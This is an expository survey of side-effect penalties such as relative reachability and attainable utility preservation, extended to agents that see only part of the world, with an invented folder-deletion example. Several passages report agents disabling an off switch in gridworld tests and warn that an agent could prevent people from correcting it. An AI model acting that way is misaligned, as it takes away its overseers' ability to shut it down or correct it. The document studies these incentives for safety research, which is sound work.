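# Reachability and attainable-utility penalties over an agent's beliefs when it cannot observe the whole world

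## What do these penalties measure, and what changes when the agent cannot see everything?

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward for side effects, which are changes to the world that the agent's task does not require. The best-known penalties measure what the agent could still do after acting, either which states of the world it could still reach or which goals it could still achieve. Their standard definitions assume that the agent sees the whole state of the world, but a robot in an office building or a program that tidies a company's servers sees only part of it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that this assumption makes the existing measures hard to apply to advanced agents, and notes that little research exists on agents that cannot see everything.

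*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual illustration. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward mentions only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything the robot might damage. This motivates penalising change in general. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb an existing order that may reflect what people want.

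A ban on all irreversible change would be too strict, because some tasks require it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the robot can walk around the vase, while it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Unlike a ban, a penalty allows irreversible damage when the task reward is large enough to outweigh it.

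### The decision model and the penalised reward

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the agent sees the full current state. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The results of an action may be random, but the agent always knows which state it is in now, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) stress in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

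At each step the agent receives the task reward minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the action produced, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The function $d$ measures how much the two differ, and the scaling factor $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalise that difference. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty exceeds the value of the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for a finished omelette. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this three-part form covers most proposals in the literature, so one can criticise the baseline, the measure and the scale separately.

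### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which means comparing the world now with the world as the agent found it. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that an agent with this baseline would resist every change, including natural processes and the actions of other people. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small test world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eaten sushi counts as a loss relative to the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away. They call this interference.

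The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. Suppose the agent's task is to take a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

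Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, removed the incentive with the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed from the previous one if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, the default is an intact vase. However, a penalty using this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the breakage is part of the default by then. The remedy is to use a model of the environment to simulate doing nothing from both the actual and baseline states, and compare the resulting futures.

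A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), shows that even that leaves a gap. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase indoors if the door stays open. The stepwise penalty applies once, when the agent opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode after all, and relying on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. Lindner and colleagues found this unsatisfactory too, partly because many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and they called offsetting an unsolved problem.

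The choice of baseline remains unsettled in practice. *Conservative Agency*'s baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this line of work as penalising deviations from a baseline in which, often, the agent takes no action. But inaction can be dangerous. If a driver on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash, and a penalty measured against a crash will not discourage much. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that "doing nothing" usually has a clear meaning in toy worlds but a much less clear one outside them.

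### Measuring the deviation

Reachability expresses how likely, or how quickly, the agent can get from one state to another if it tries. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies (rules for choosing actions), $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a state that lies ten certain steps away scores about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. With $\gamma_r=1$, speed no longer matters and the formula gives the highest probability of ever arriving.

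The unreachability penalty asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s;s')=1-R(s;s')$$

This penalty's weakness is that any irreversible step raises it to its maximum of 1, so after breaking one vase the agent can break ninety-nine more with no further penalty.

Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\left(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\right)$$

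Each broken vase makes more states unreachable, all those where that vase is whole, so the penalty grows with the damage.

Attainable utility replaces "can the agent reach this state?" with "how well could the agent do at this goal?". It is the most value the agent could obtain from here for a given reward function. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in it over a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which serve only to measure impact and do not direct the task. In the version of Turner and colleagues,

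$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

where $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the value the agent could obtain under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued $R_i$ from then on, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. They divide the sum by a scale, in the simplest case $\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter, and multiply the result by a factor $\lambda$ that plays the part of $\beta$. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward function per state, each paying 1 for arriving there.

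The two formulas also treat gains differently. Relative reachability uses a truncated difference, $\max(\cdot,0)$, which counts losses and ignores gains, while AUP uses the absolute difference, which counts both. Turner and colleagues justify penalizing gains with the example of shutdown. Suppose somebody will switch the agent off if it does nothing. An agent that prevents this can achieve more than it could under the baseline. A truncated penalty ignores that gain, while an absolute one penalizes it heavily. But the absolute penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. Either kind of difference can be used with either reachability or attainable utility.

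### The gridworld comparisons of 2018 and 2019

Krakovna and colleagues compared these choices in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. Their agent learned a table of action values over 10,000 episodes. They scored its behaviour from 0 (the unsafe behaviour) to 1 (the best possible) and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agent took the dish away, and came close to 1 with either inaction baseline. Unreachability passed with every baseline, but only because the agent could not get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant. In the belt-and-vase world, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, because the agent put the vase back. All measures did well there with the stepwise baseline.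 In a third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either down into a corner, where it would stay for good, or to the right, where it could still be moved. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, and the other two measures came close to 1. A separate test with an off switch supported the argument about shutdown. With the inaction baseline, agents given the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, and agents given the absolute versions left it alone.

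Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, four from earlier work and a new one with an off switch. AUP, with 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions, achieved the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline and truncated differences, failed the off-switch and offsetting tests. AUP also failed the offsetting test when they gave it an inaction baseline, and the off-switch test when they gave it truncated differences. These two design choices therefore explain more of the gap than whether the penalty is based on states or goals.

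All of this evidence about incentives comes from worlds small enough to tabulate. For each penalty and world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that scored best on the designers' own measure of good behaviour, so the scores show each penalty at its most favourable setting. They also supplied a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. A designer whose agent sees only part of the world can neither tune $\beta$ this way nor supply such a model.

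### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. The POMDP adds a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Karl Johan Åström's work in control theory and credits Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra with establishing it in artificial intelligence.

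Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over hidden states given its past actions and observations. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it replaces the old belief $b$ with a new belief $b'$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}p(s'|s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\,|\,a,b)}$$

The sum is the probability that the action led to state $s'$, before the new observation is taken into account. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the agent's model of the world is correct, the belief contains all the information in the agent's history that bears on the current state, so the agent doesn't also need to remember the individual observations.

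The agent can therefore treat the belief itself as a state. Kaelbling and colleagues call the result a belief MDP. Its states are beliefs, its actions are the original ones, and its transitions follow from the update rule, because each action leads to one new belief for each observation that might come. Its reward is the average of the original reward over the belief, $\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$. If the model is correct, the belief gives the true probabilities of the hidden states, so the agent is not rewarded merely for believing that things are going well. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original problem. The one complication is that even two hidden states give infinitely many beliefs.

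### An example: clearing out a folder

In an invented example, an agent has to free disk space and is considering one large folder. It can read an access log, archive the folder, delete it or do nothing. Archiving moves the folder to slower storage, from which the agent can restore it, while deletion is permanent. Another team in the company may have an automated job that reads the folder, but the agent cannot see whether such a job exists. The job's dependence on the folder is an outside variable, which is a feature of another system or person that the action may affect and the agent does not observe.

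Before looking at anything, the agent gives dependence a probability of 0.1. The log may show a mark for recent access. If the job depends on the folder, the mark appears with probability 0.9. If it does not, some other program may still have touched the folder, and the mark appears with probability 0.1. The agent reads the log and sees the mark. Reading has not changed the folder or the job, so the prediction step leaves the belief as it was, and the update is

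$$\Pr(\text{depends}\,|\,\text{mark})=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=\frac{0.09}{0.18}=0.5$$

The mark is nine times as likely under dependence, but dependence was initially one-ninth as likely as the alternative, so seeing the mark brings the probability of dependence to 0.5. Without the mark, the probability would have dropped to $0.01/0.82$, or about 0.012. The agent gets one reading, because a second look at the same log would give no new evidence.

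This POMDP is what Fijalkow and colleagues call posterior-deterministic, meaning that the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. All of the agent's uncertainty comes from its initial belief, which makes the case unusually simple.

Suppose the agent could see the dependence. Deletion earns a task reward of 1, and archiving earns 0.8 because the archive still takes up some room. Relative reachability uses two conditions in place of a full list of states: the folder is in its original place, and the team's job can run. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states when a full list is too long. Reachability is undiscounted, so an interruption the agent can undo adds no penalty. AUP uses a single auxiliary reward function that gives a reward of 1 if the job can run at the end of the week. The baseline is inaction, under which the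 folder stays where it is.

| Action | Task reward | Relative reachability: job depends | Relative reachability: job does not | AUP: job depends | AUP: job does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With $\beta=0.3$, if the job depends on the folder, deletion is worth 0.7 under either penalty, and archiving is better. If the job does not depend on the folder, deletion is worth 0.85 under relative reachability and 1 under AUP, and deletion is better. The right choice therefore depends on whether the job needs the folder, which is the one fact the agent cannot see.

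The penalty also depends on which conditions are counted. If all six combinations of folder status (in place, archived, deleted) and dependence (yes, no) count equally, deletion gets a penalty of one third whether or not the other team depends on the folder, because the agent loses two reachable states in each case. Relative reachability reflects harm to the other team only if the list of states, or the weights on them, represent that harm.

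### Which terms lose their meaning

When the dependence is hidden again, the task reward still carries over through the formula for $\rho$, and $\beta$ and the choice between truncated and absolute differences carry over too. The problem is with the inputs to $d$.

The agent only partly knows the current state $s_{t+1}$. After a deletion, it knows that the folder is gone but not whether a job depended on it, so it cannot tell whether the relative reachability penalty is 1 or 0.5.

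The agent is even less certain about the baseline $s'_{t+1}$, because that state never happened. Randomness causes a version of this problem even when the agent can see the whole world. On AXRP, Krakovna described a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. She argued that the agent's action should be compared with what that person would in fact have done, not with an average over both possibilities. By the same reasoning, deletion in a world with a dependent job should be compared with inaction in that same world. Observations also make the baseline ambiguous. An agent that had done nothing from the start would not have read the log and would still assign dependence a probability of 0.1, whereas a stepwise baseline branches off after the agent reads the log and so uses 0.5. The standard definitions contain no beliefs, so this choice does not arise in them.

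Reachability, $R(x;y)$, depends on the hidden state in more than one way. The agent does not know the starting state $x$. The maximum is taken over policies that choose an action for each state, but the agent can respond only to what it has observed, so it cannot follow such a policy when two states look alike to it. Arrival at $y$ still depends on the true state of the world, so the probability of arriving is well defined for any policy the agent can carry out, but the agent may arrive without noticing.

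AUP has the same gaps, because $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ and the scale are all functions of the state. Learning is also a problem. The learning rule that Turner and colleagues use needs the current state, the next state and the auxiliary reward at every step, and an agent that never finds out whether the other team's job ran cannot supply that reward. Turner and colleagues speculated, without testing it, that a few auxiliary goals somewhat relevant to the task would be enough to make an agent cautious in a partially observable world.

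If beliefs replace states throughout, relative reachability also needs a way to weight beliefs, because the factor $1/|S|$ averages over a finite list of states and beliefs form a continuum. Averaging over the hidden states avoids that choice, but then the order of operations has to be chosen. Both penalties take a maximum over policies and a truncated or absolute difference, and the result can depend on whether the agent averages before or after these steps.

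## Which existing proposals already allow for what the agent cannot see?

Alexander Turner, later lead author of *Conservative Agency*, proposed the first version of AUP in a 2018 online post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. It works out what an agent can achieve from the agent's own actions and observations rather than from states of the world, so an agent that sees only part of the world can use it. Most later work went back to fully visible states. The closest to an exception is a 2022 decision problem in which the agent sees the physical world but does not yet know what its designers want.

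### Attainable utility over histories

A history $h$ is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations, $a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots$, and $h_{<t}$ is the part before time $t$. A utility function $u$ gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent also needs a predictive model $p(o_t|h_{<t}a_t)$, which gives the probability of the next observation given the history and action. The model may use hidden states internally, but the penalty depends only on its predictions.

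Turner's follow-up post, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, defines attainable utility in one long formula, which is equivalent to two short rules:

$$Q_u(h_{<k}a_k)=\sum_{o_k}p(o_k|h_{<k}a_k)\,V_u(h_{1:k})$$

$$V_u(h_{1:k})=\begin{cases}\max_{a}Q_u(h_{1:k}\,a) & \text{if } k<m\\[2pt] u(h_{1:m}) & \text{if } k=m\end{cases}$$

Here $h_{1:k}$ is the history up to and including time $k$, $V_u(h_{1:k})$ is the best expected score from that point on, and $m$ is the final time. This is an expectimax, a calculation that alternates expected values with maxima. It works backwards from time $m$. For every history that could have occurred by then, the agent finds which last action has the highest expected score. It uses those scores to choose the action before that, and so on back to $a_t$.

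Each maximum comes after the sum over earlier observations, so the agent can base a choice on anything it would have observed by then, and on nothing else. This removes one difficulty with the reachability formula $R(x;y)$, whose maximum includes policies that an agent with a partial view could not carry out.

The two posts differ in how much of the history is scored. In the original 2018 post, published under the name TurnTrout, Turner scored only the part from time $t$ onwards, so that past successes would not count as present ability, although the predictions still used the whole history. A reader objected in a comment that the score should be able to depend on every observation, because utility is "really" a function of a state. The formula in the follow-up post scores the whole history, $h_{1:m}$. The difference matters when an early observation is the only clue to something hidden,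 as the folder example will show.

### The comparison with doing nothing

The penalty applies to each action in a plan separately. Suppose the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down. To assess crossing the room, the agent compares two futures. In one it opens the door, crosses the room and waits for one step. In the other it opens the door and waits for two steps. It then works out how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal from the end of each future:

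$$\text{Penalty}=\sum_{u}w_u\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\right]\right|$$

Here $w_u$ is the weight on each utility function, and the expectations are over the observations that the agent's model predicts. Waiting until the end of the plan gives delayed effects time to appear. Other effects, such as a temporary improvement in the agent's own abilities, fade by then, so Turner suggested also computing the difference right after the action and using the larger of the two.

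The agent averages attainable utility over everything it might observe in each future before taking the difference. This matters when something is hidden, because if an action would make a goal easier in half of the cases and equally harder in the other half, the penalty for that goal is zero. Krakovna argued against comparing one average with another in this way, using the example of the person who may eat the sushi.

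To set the scale of the penalty, the 2018 version uses a small reference action. Turner imagined a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal becomes the unit of impact, and the designers allow the agent a budget of $N$ units:

$$u'_A(h)=u_A(h)-\sum_t\frac{\text{Penalty}_t}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}$$

where $u_A$ is the agent's own task utility. Since $u_A$ never exceeds 1 and doing nothing costs nothing, the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty is above 1. Several rules protect the unit itself. The agent re-estimates it at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value so far, and any action that it expects to increase the unit gets a flat penalty of 1.01. If the unit falls to zero, every action other than doing nothing gets the same 1.01, and the agent stops.

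Turner illustrated the arithmetic with a robot that can knock over a bucket of paint or enter a closet through a one-way door. There are four equally weighted auxiliary goals: floor painted, floor not painted, robot in the closet, and robot not in the closet. The budget is one unit, which equals 0.5. Knocking over the bucket rules out only the unpainted floor, so the penalty is 1/4, or 0.5 when divided by the unit. The robot's task is to get the floor painted, which is worth 1, so knocking over the bucket has a net value of 0.5. Entering the closet rules out both painting the floor and being anywhere else, so it has a scaled penalty of 1 and earns no task utility. The robot therefore paints the floor and then does nothing.

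A commenter doubted that such an agent could do much outside examples like this one. The reference action might be familiar and harmless, while any other action makes people slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Uncertainty makes this worse, because an agent unsure how people will react expects almost every action to slightly change its chance of being switched off. With a unit of 0.0001 and a budget of ten units, for instance, an action that changed this chance by more than a tenth of a percentage point could exceed the budget. Turner acknowledged that the unit does not include such noise, but expected the result to be an agent that avoids actions people might disapprove of. The post contains no experiment that tests whether this sensitivity would make the agent cautious or useless.

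### A belief about the off switch

In one of Turner's examples, the agent cannot see whether a person intends to switch it off. The three auxiliary goals are to stand in the left, centre or right square of a small corridor. If the agent gives shutdown a probability of $q$ and does nothing, it can achieve each goal with probability $1-q$. If it disables the switch, it can achieve each for certain. Disabling the switch therefore has a raw penalty of $q$, or $2q$ after division by 0.5. At $q=0.95$ the scaled penalty is 1.9, which is over the limit of 1. If the agent switches itself off instead, the scaled penalty is only 0.1, because it gives up abilities it expected to lose anyway.

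Turner then asked what happens if the agent's belief is wrong. The agent initially puts the probability of shutdown at 0.001, and the person has to spend a turn taking out the switch before pressing it. The penalty for disabling the switch is tiny at first. Once the agent sees the person take out the switch, it becomes nearly certain of being shut down. The baseline changes with that belief, and the penalty jumps to 1.9. The agent never disables the switch.

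This is reassuring, but in this example the probability of shutdown conveniently determines both the penalty for disabling the switch and the agent's reason for doing so. An agent that thinks shutdown unlikely has little to gain by preventing it, at most $q$, against a penalty of $2q$. In the folder example, the probability that another team's job needs the folder affects only the penalty. The disk space is worth the same either way, so an agent that underestimates this probability faces a smaller penalty but has just as much reason to delete the folder.

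### The dispute over whether AUP is about state

The history-based definition led to a long misunderstanding, and Turner complained in an online discussion that readers kept taking AUP for a measure of how much the state of the world changes. He conceded that AUP does depend on states in an MDP, but only because the agent observes those states. In general, he argued, impact depends on how well the agent can bring about favourable sequences of actions and observations, which can be calculated with an ordinary predictive model.

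For contrast, he listed what relative reachability would need in the real world. The agent would first have to turn its observations into a probability distribution over possible physical worlds, using some fixed vocabulary for describing them. It would need a model of what it can reach from each of those worlds, and a second distribution over the worlds that would have resulted if it had done nothing. It would also need a distance measure that sets how much each difference between worlds matters, and weights for the states worth caring about. It would then have to calculate the loss of reachability from each possible starting world and combine the results. If the agent later described the world in different terms, the designers would have to revise much of this.

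A POMDP supplies about half of the list: the agent's belief, a second belief for the case of inaction, and a transition function that determines what the agent can reach. The designers must still choose the distance and the weights. Similarly, AUP requires someone to choose the auxiliary goals.

Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the relative reachability work, replied that she still did not understand what the penalty was a function of. She asked whether Turner meant that an agent in the real world would get the same penalty in every state, and said a definition of AUP for a POMDP would help as an intermediate case. Another participant suggested that if AUP did not restrict effects on the world, "impact measure" was the wrong name for it.

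Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the penalty does depend on the state. An agent that has taken over the world can achieve far more than before, so it gets a large penalty. He took Turner to mean that one can understand the main effects of AUP without thinking about states. He compared this to predicting whether someone is about to leave the house. Checking whether they are wearing shoes helps, but their plans for the day explain why they are leaving. AUP is supposed to discourage the agent from acquiring resources and making irreversible changes, since both affect its ability to pursue a wide range of goals, however one describes the states.

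Krakovna accepted most of this and worked out what independence from the description of states would require. Suppose an auxiliary reward function rewards having a vase in the room. If the designers refine their description to distinguish green vases from blue ones, both kinds still earn the reward, and the penalty does not change. But a random reward function drawn over the finer description may reward only green vases, and then the penalty does change. Relative reachability behaves the same way if it counts sets of states, such as all those with a vase of either colour. Krakovna concluded that, for either measure to be independent of the description, designers must define it over the coarsest description that still distinguishes everything the true reward function distinguishes.

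That condition weakens Turner's claim to an advantage, because designers who knew which distinctions affect the true reward would have less need for a side-effect penalty. Shah's defence also covers only part of what a penalty is for. Seizing resources changes an agent's prospects under almost any goal, but breaking another team's job may leave the agent as capable as before. The penalty then depends on whether one of the auxiliary goals concerns that job.

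### The missing POMDP definition

Nobody in the discussion wrote down the definition that Krakovna had asked for, and the 2022 paper by Turner and two co-authors does not contain it either. The expectimax formula comes close to supplying one, however. All it takes from the world is a probability for the next observation, and a POMDP provides that:

$$p(o|h,a)=\sum_{s'}O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}p(s'|s,a)\,b_h(s)$$

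where $b_h$ is the belief after history $h$. The right-hand side is the denominator of the belief update. Putting it into Turner's formula gives a version of AUP for a POMDP in which the agent never needs to know the state. This is an inference from the two definitions, and it leaves open what the auxiliary utility functions should score.

The penalty could score only what the agent will observe, but then harm that leaves no trace in the observations would add nothing to it. A commenter on the 2018 post described an extreme case in which the agent turns off its observations for an hour while a second agent kills everybody and replaces them with robots that behave as the people would have. Afterwards, the agent sees what it would have seen anyway.

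In a milder version of the folder example, the auxiliary goal is to get through the week without a complaint from another team. The agent has seen the mark in the log, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 that the team's job depends on the folder. If the job breaks, somebody complains to the agent with probability $r$, and by then it is too late to restore the folder. The chance of a week without complaints is $1-0.5r$ if the agent deletes the folder and 1 if it does nothing, so the unscaled penalty is $0.5r$. If 60% of broken jobs lead to a complaint, the penalty is 0.3. If the other team doesn't know which program deleted its data, $r$ is zero and so is the penalty, even though the damage is the same.

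Turner argued that any action that changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal must also change how well it can pursue at least one other goal. A commenter found the proof unclear but noted that such a goal is easy to construct by giving one score to every history that begins with the action and a different score to every history that begins with inaction. The result offers little protection, because a goal like this responds to the action itself, regardless of how the action affects anyone. The goal is also drawn from the set of all computable utility functions, while designers can use only a short list. For a robot on a factory floor, Turner suggested goals moderately related to cleaning and stacking pallets.

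The other possibility is a utility function that estimates the hidden state and scores the estimate. One participant in the discussion about states had assumed that if AUP worked at all, it would be because some auxiliary functions did this. The definition allows it. For example, the score of a history can be the probability, given everything in that history, that the other team's job can still run. This probability is 0.5 after the mark and a deletion, and 1 after inaction, so the penalty is 0.5 whether or not anybody ever complains.

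Scoring the whole history gives a different result here from scoring only its later part. The agent read the log before it deleted the folder, so a utility function that receives only the history from the deletion onwards does not receive the mark and must use the initial probability of dependence, 0.1. It gives deletion a score of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1, a fifth of the penalty from scoring the whole history. This makes the formula in the follow-up post better suited to hidden states, although Turner did not give this as a reason for the change.

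Turner's 2018 experiments used seven gridworlds in which the full state was visible on the board, so they do not bear on any of this. The planning agent had access to the simulator, and each of its auxiliary functions rewarded one arrangement of the board. It behaved as intended in all seven, including the sushi, conveyor-belt and off-switch worlds. A version that learned a table of values had trouble in two, because it could compare the results of waiting for only one step.

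### A POMDP that hides only the goal

The work closest to a penalty derived from a POMDP deals with an agent that is uncertain about its reward function rather than about the physical state. Designers often correct a reward function after they see a mistake, but Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that this is too late if a factory robot has already broken the expensive equipment. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model this situation as a game between a person and an agent. Both see the full physical state, but only the person knows the true reward function. The agent has a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, and the person reveals the true one at a random time $t$. Until then the agent learns nothing more about it, and the agent's actions don't affect when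 the correction comes.

They call this a delayed specification game, and it also describes ordinary situations. A driver without a passenger is better off waiting where many trips are likely to begin, and a restaurant prepares for a range of orders before the first customer arrives.

Their main theorem splits the value of the agent's behaviour before the correction into two parts:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar R(s_i)\right]\right]+\mathbb{E}_{t,\,s_t}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\right]$$

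Here $\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions. $\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$ of the value the agent could obtain from state $s_t$ onwards if it knew the reward function, excluding the current step's reward and rescaled. The proof splits the agent's life at time $t$, when the correction comes. Before then, the agent cannot adapt to the true reward function, so on average it collects $\bar R$. Afterwards, it knows the true function and can follow the best policy for it, so the value it can obtain depends only on its state at the correction. A good policy therefore balances reward now against the ability to pursue many possible goals later.

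The balance depends on when the agent expects the correction. Turner and colleagues consider the case where it comes with the same probability $p$ at every step. The problem then reduces to an ordinary MDP with reward $(1-p)\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}[V^*_R(s)]$ and discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$, where $V^*_R(s)$ is the best value obtainable from $s$ under $R$. This helps because POMDPs are in general much harder to solve than MDPs. The reduction works because the agent's belief about the goal stays the same until the correction makes it certain, so there are no intermediate beliefs to plan for.

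An equivalent form of the reward looks much like a side-effect penalty:

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\right]-V^*_R(s_i)\right]$$

where $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state after $i$ steps of a baseline policy such as doing nothing. The weight $p/(1-p)$ plays the part of $\beta$. It is about 0.01 when $p=0.01$, 0.11 when $p=0.1$ and 1 when $p=0.5$. As $p$ approaches 0 the weight goes to 0, and as $p$ approaches 1 it grows without limit. (An earlier version of the paper described the first limit as infinite; the version of November 2022 no longer does.) An agent that expects no correction has no reason, within this game, to keep its options open for one.

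The formula differs from AUP in two important ways. First, the comparison with inaction does not affect which policy is best, because the value the agent would have had after following the baseline from the start is the same whatever it actually does. The long argument over baselines therefore does not arise in this game. Second, the formula has no absolute value or truncation, so the agent benefits from becoming more able to achieve things. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing the world with people might then prevent them from correcting it. The agent cannot do this in the game, where it has no influence over when the correction happens, but it could outside the game.

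They tested AUP against this standard in two gridworlds with episodes of 20 steps. In one, taken from the earlier experiments, the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner. In the other, a person walks back and forth and the agent should avoid bumping into them. They compared an AUP agent that had 20 random auxiliary reward functions with an agent that maximised only the task reward. After ten steps they "corrected" both agents, adding the reward from the first ten steps to the best value obtainable afterwards under a reward function that neither agent had seen.

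Across 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions, the AUP agent scored higher on 78% in the box world and on 49% in the world with the person. Its average advantage was 15.59 in the box world and 1.22 in the world with the person, where the median was slightly below zero. Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. Every state has the same average reward in these random draws, so by their theorem the agents' average scores can differ only because of their ability to pursue later goals. A box stuck in a corner permanently reduces that ability, while bumping into somebody may hardly reduce it. This would explain the result, but the paper does not test it.

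The AUP agent did far better when the true reward function was the task reward minus 2 for the side effect. Its advantage was 472 in the box world and 495 in the other. These figures are large because the score covers a long future. At the paper's discount factor of 0.996, a loss of 2 at every step adds up to 500. When the experimenters reversed the sign of that reward function, so that causing the side effect was good, the AUP agent fell behind by only 2 and 20 because it had kept both possibilities open. Turner and colleagues note that they did not derive AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game. The experiments show that AUP does fairly well by the game's standard in two small worlds that the agent can see completely.

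If the physical state is also hidden, most of the answer can be inferred from the proof. The agent's life can still be divided at the time of correction, and the average reward still applies to the first part. But after the correction the agent knows its goal without knowing the state, so $V^*_R(s)$ must be replaced by the best value obtainable from a belief. This value is never more than the average of $V^*_R(s)$ over that belief, since the agent cannot fit its actions to a state it cannot identify. The easy reduction to a small MDP is lost because the belief about the physical state changes with every observation. Information also becomes valuable, because an agent that knows more about the world at the time of correction can pursue the revealed goal better.

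In the folder example, suppose there is a 0.5 probability that the designers will later say the other team's job matters and is worth 1, and that otherwise they will say it does not matter. Deleting the folder would reduce expected later value by 0.5 if the agent could see that the job depends on the folder, and by nothing if it could see that the job does not. If the agent assigns probability 0.5 to the dependence, the expected loss is 0.25. The agent averages over hidden states because the objective in the game is to maximise expected reward.

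### Learned values and the case against full observability

A designer can compute every attainable value exactly in gridworlds of this size, but not in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using a single randomly generated auxiliary reward function. They report only a modest overhead, and Turner adds in his dissertation that AUP did not sacrifice performance on the intended task.

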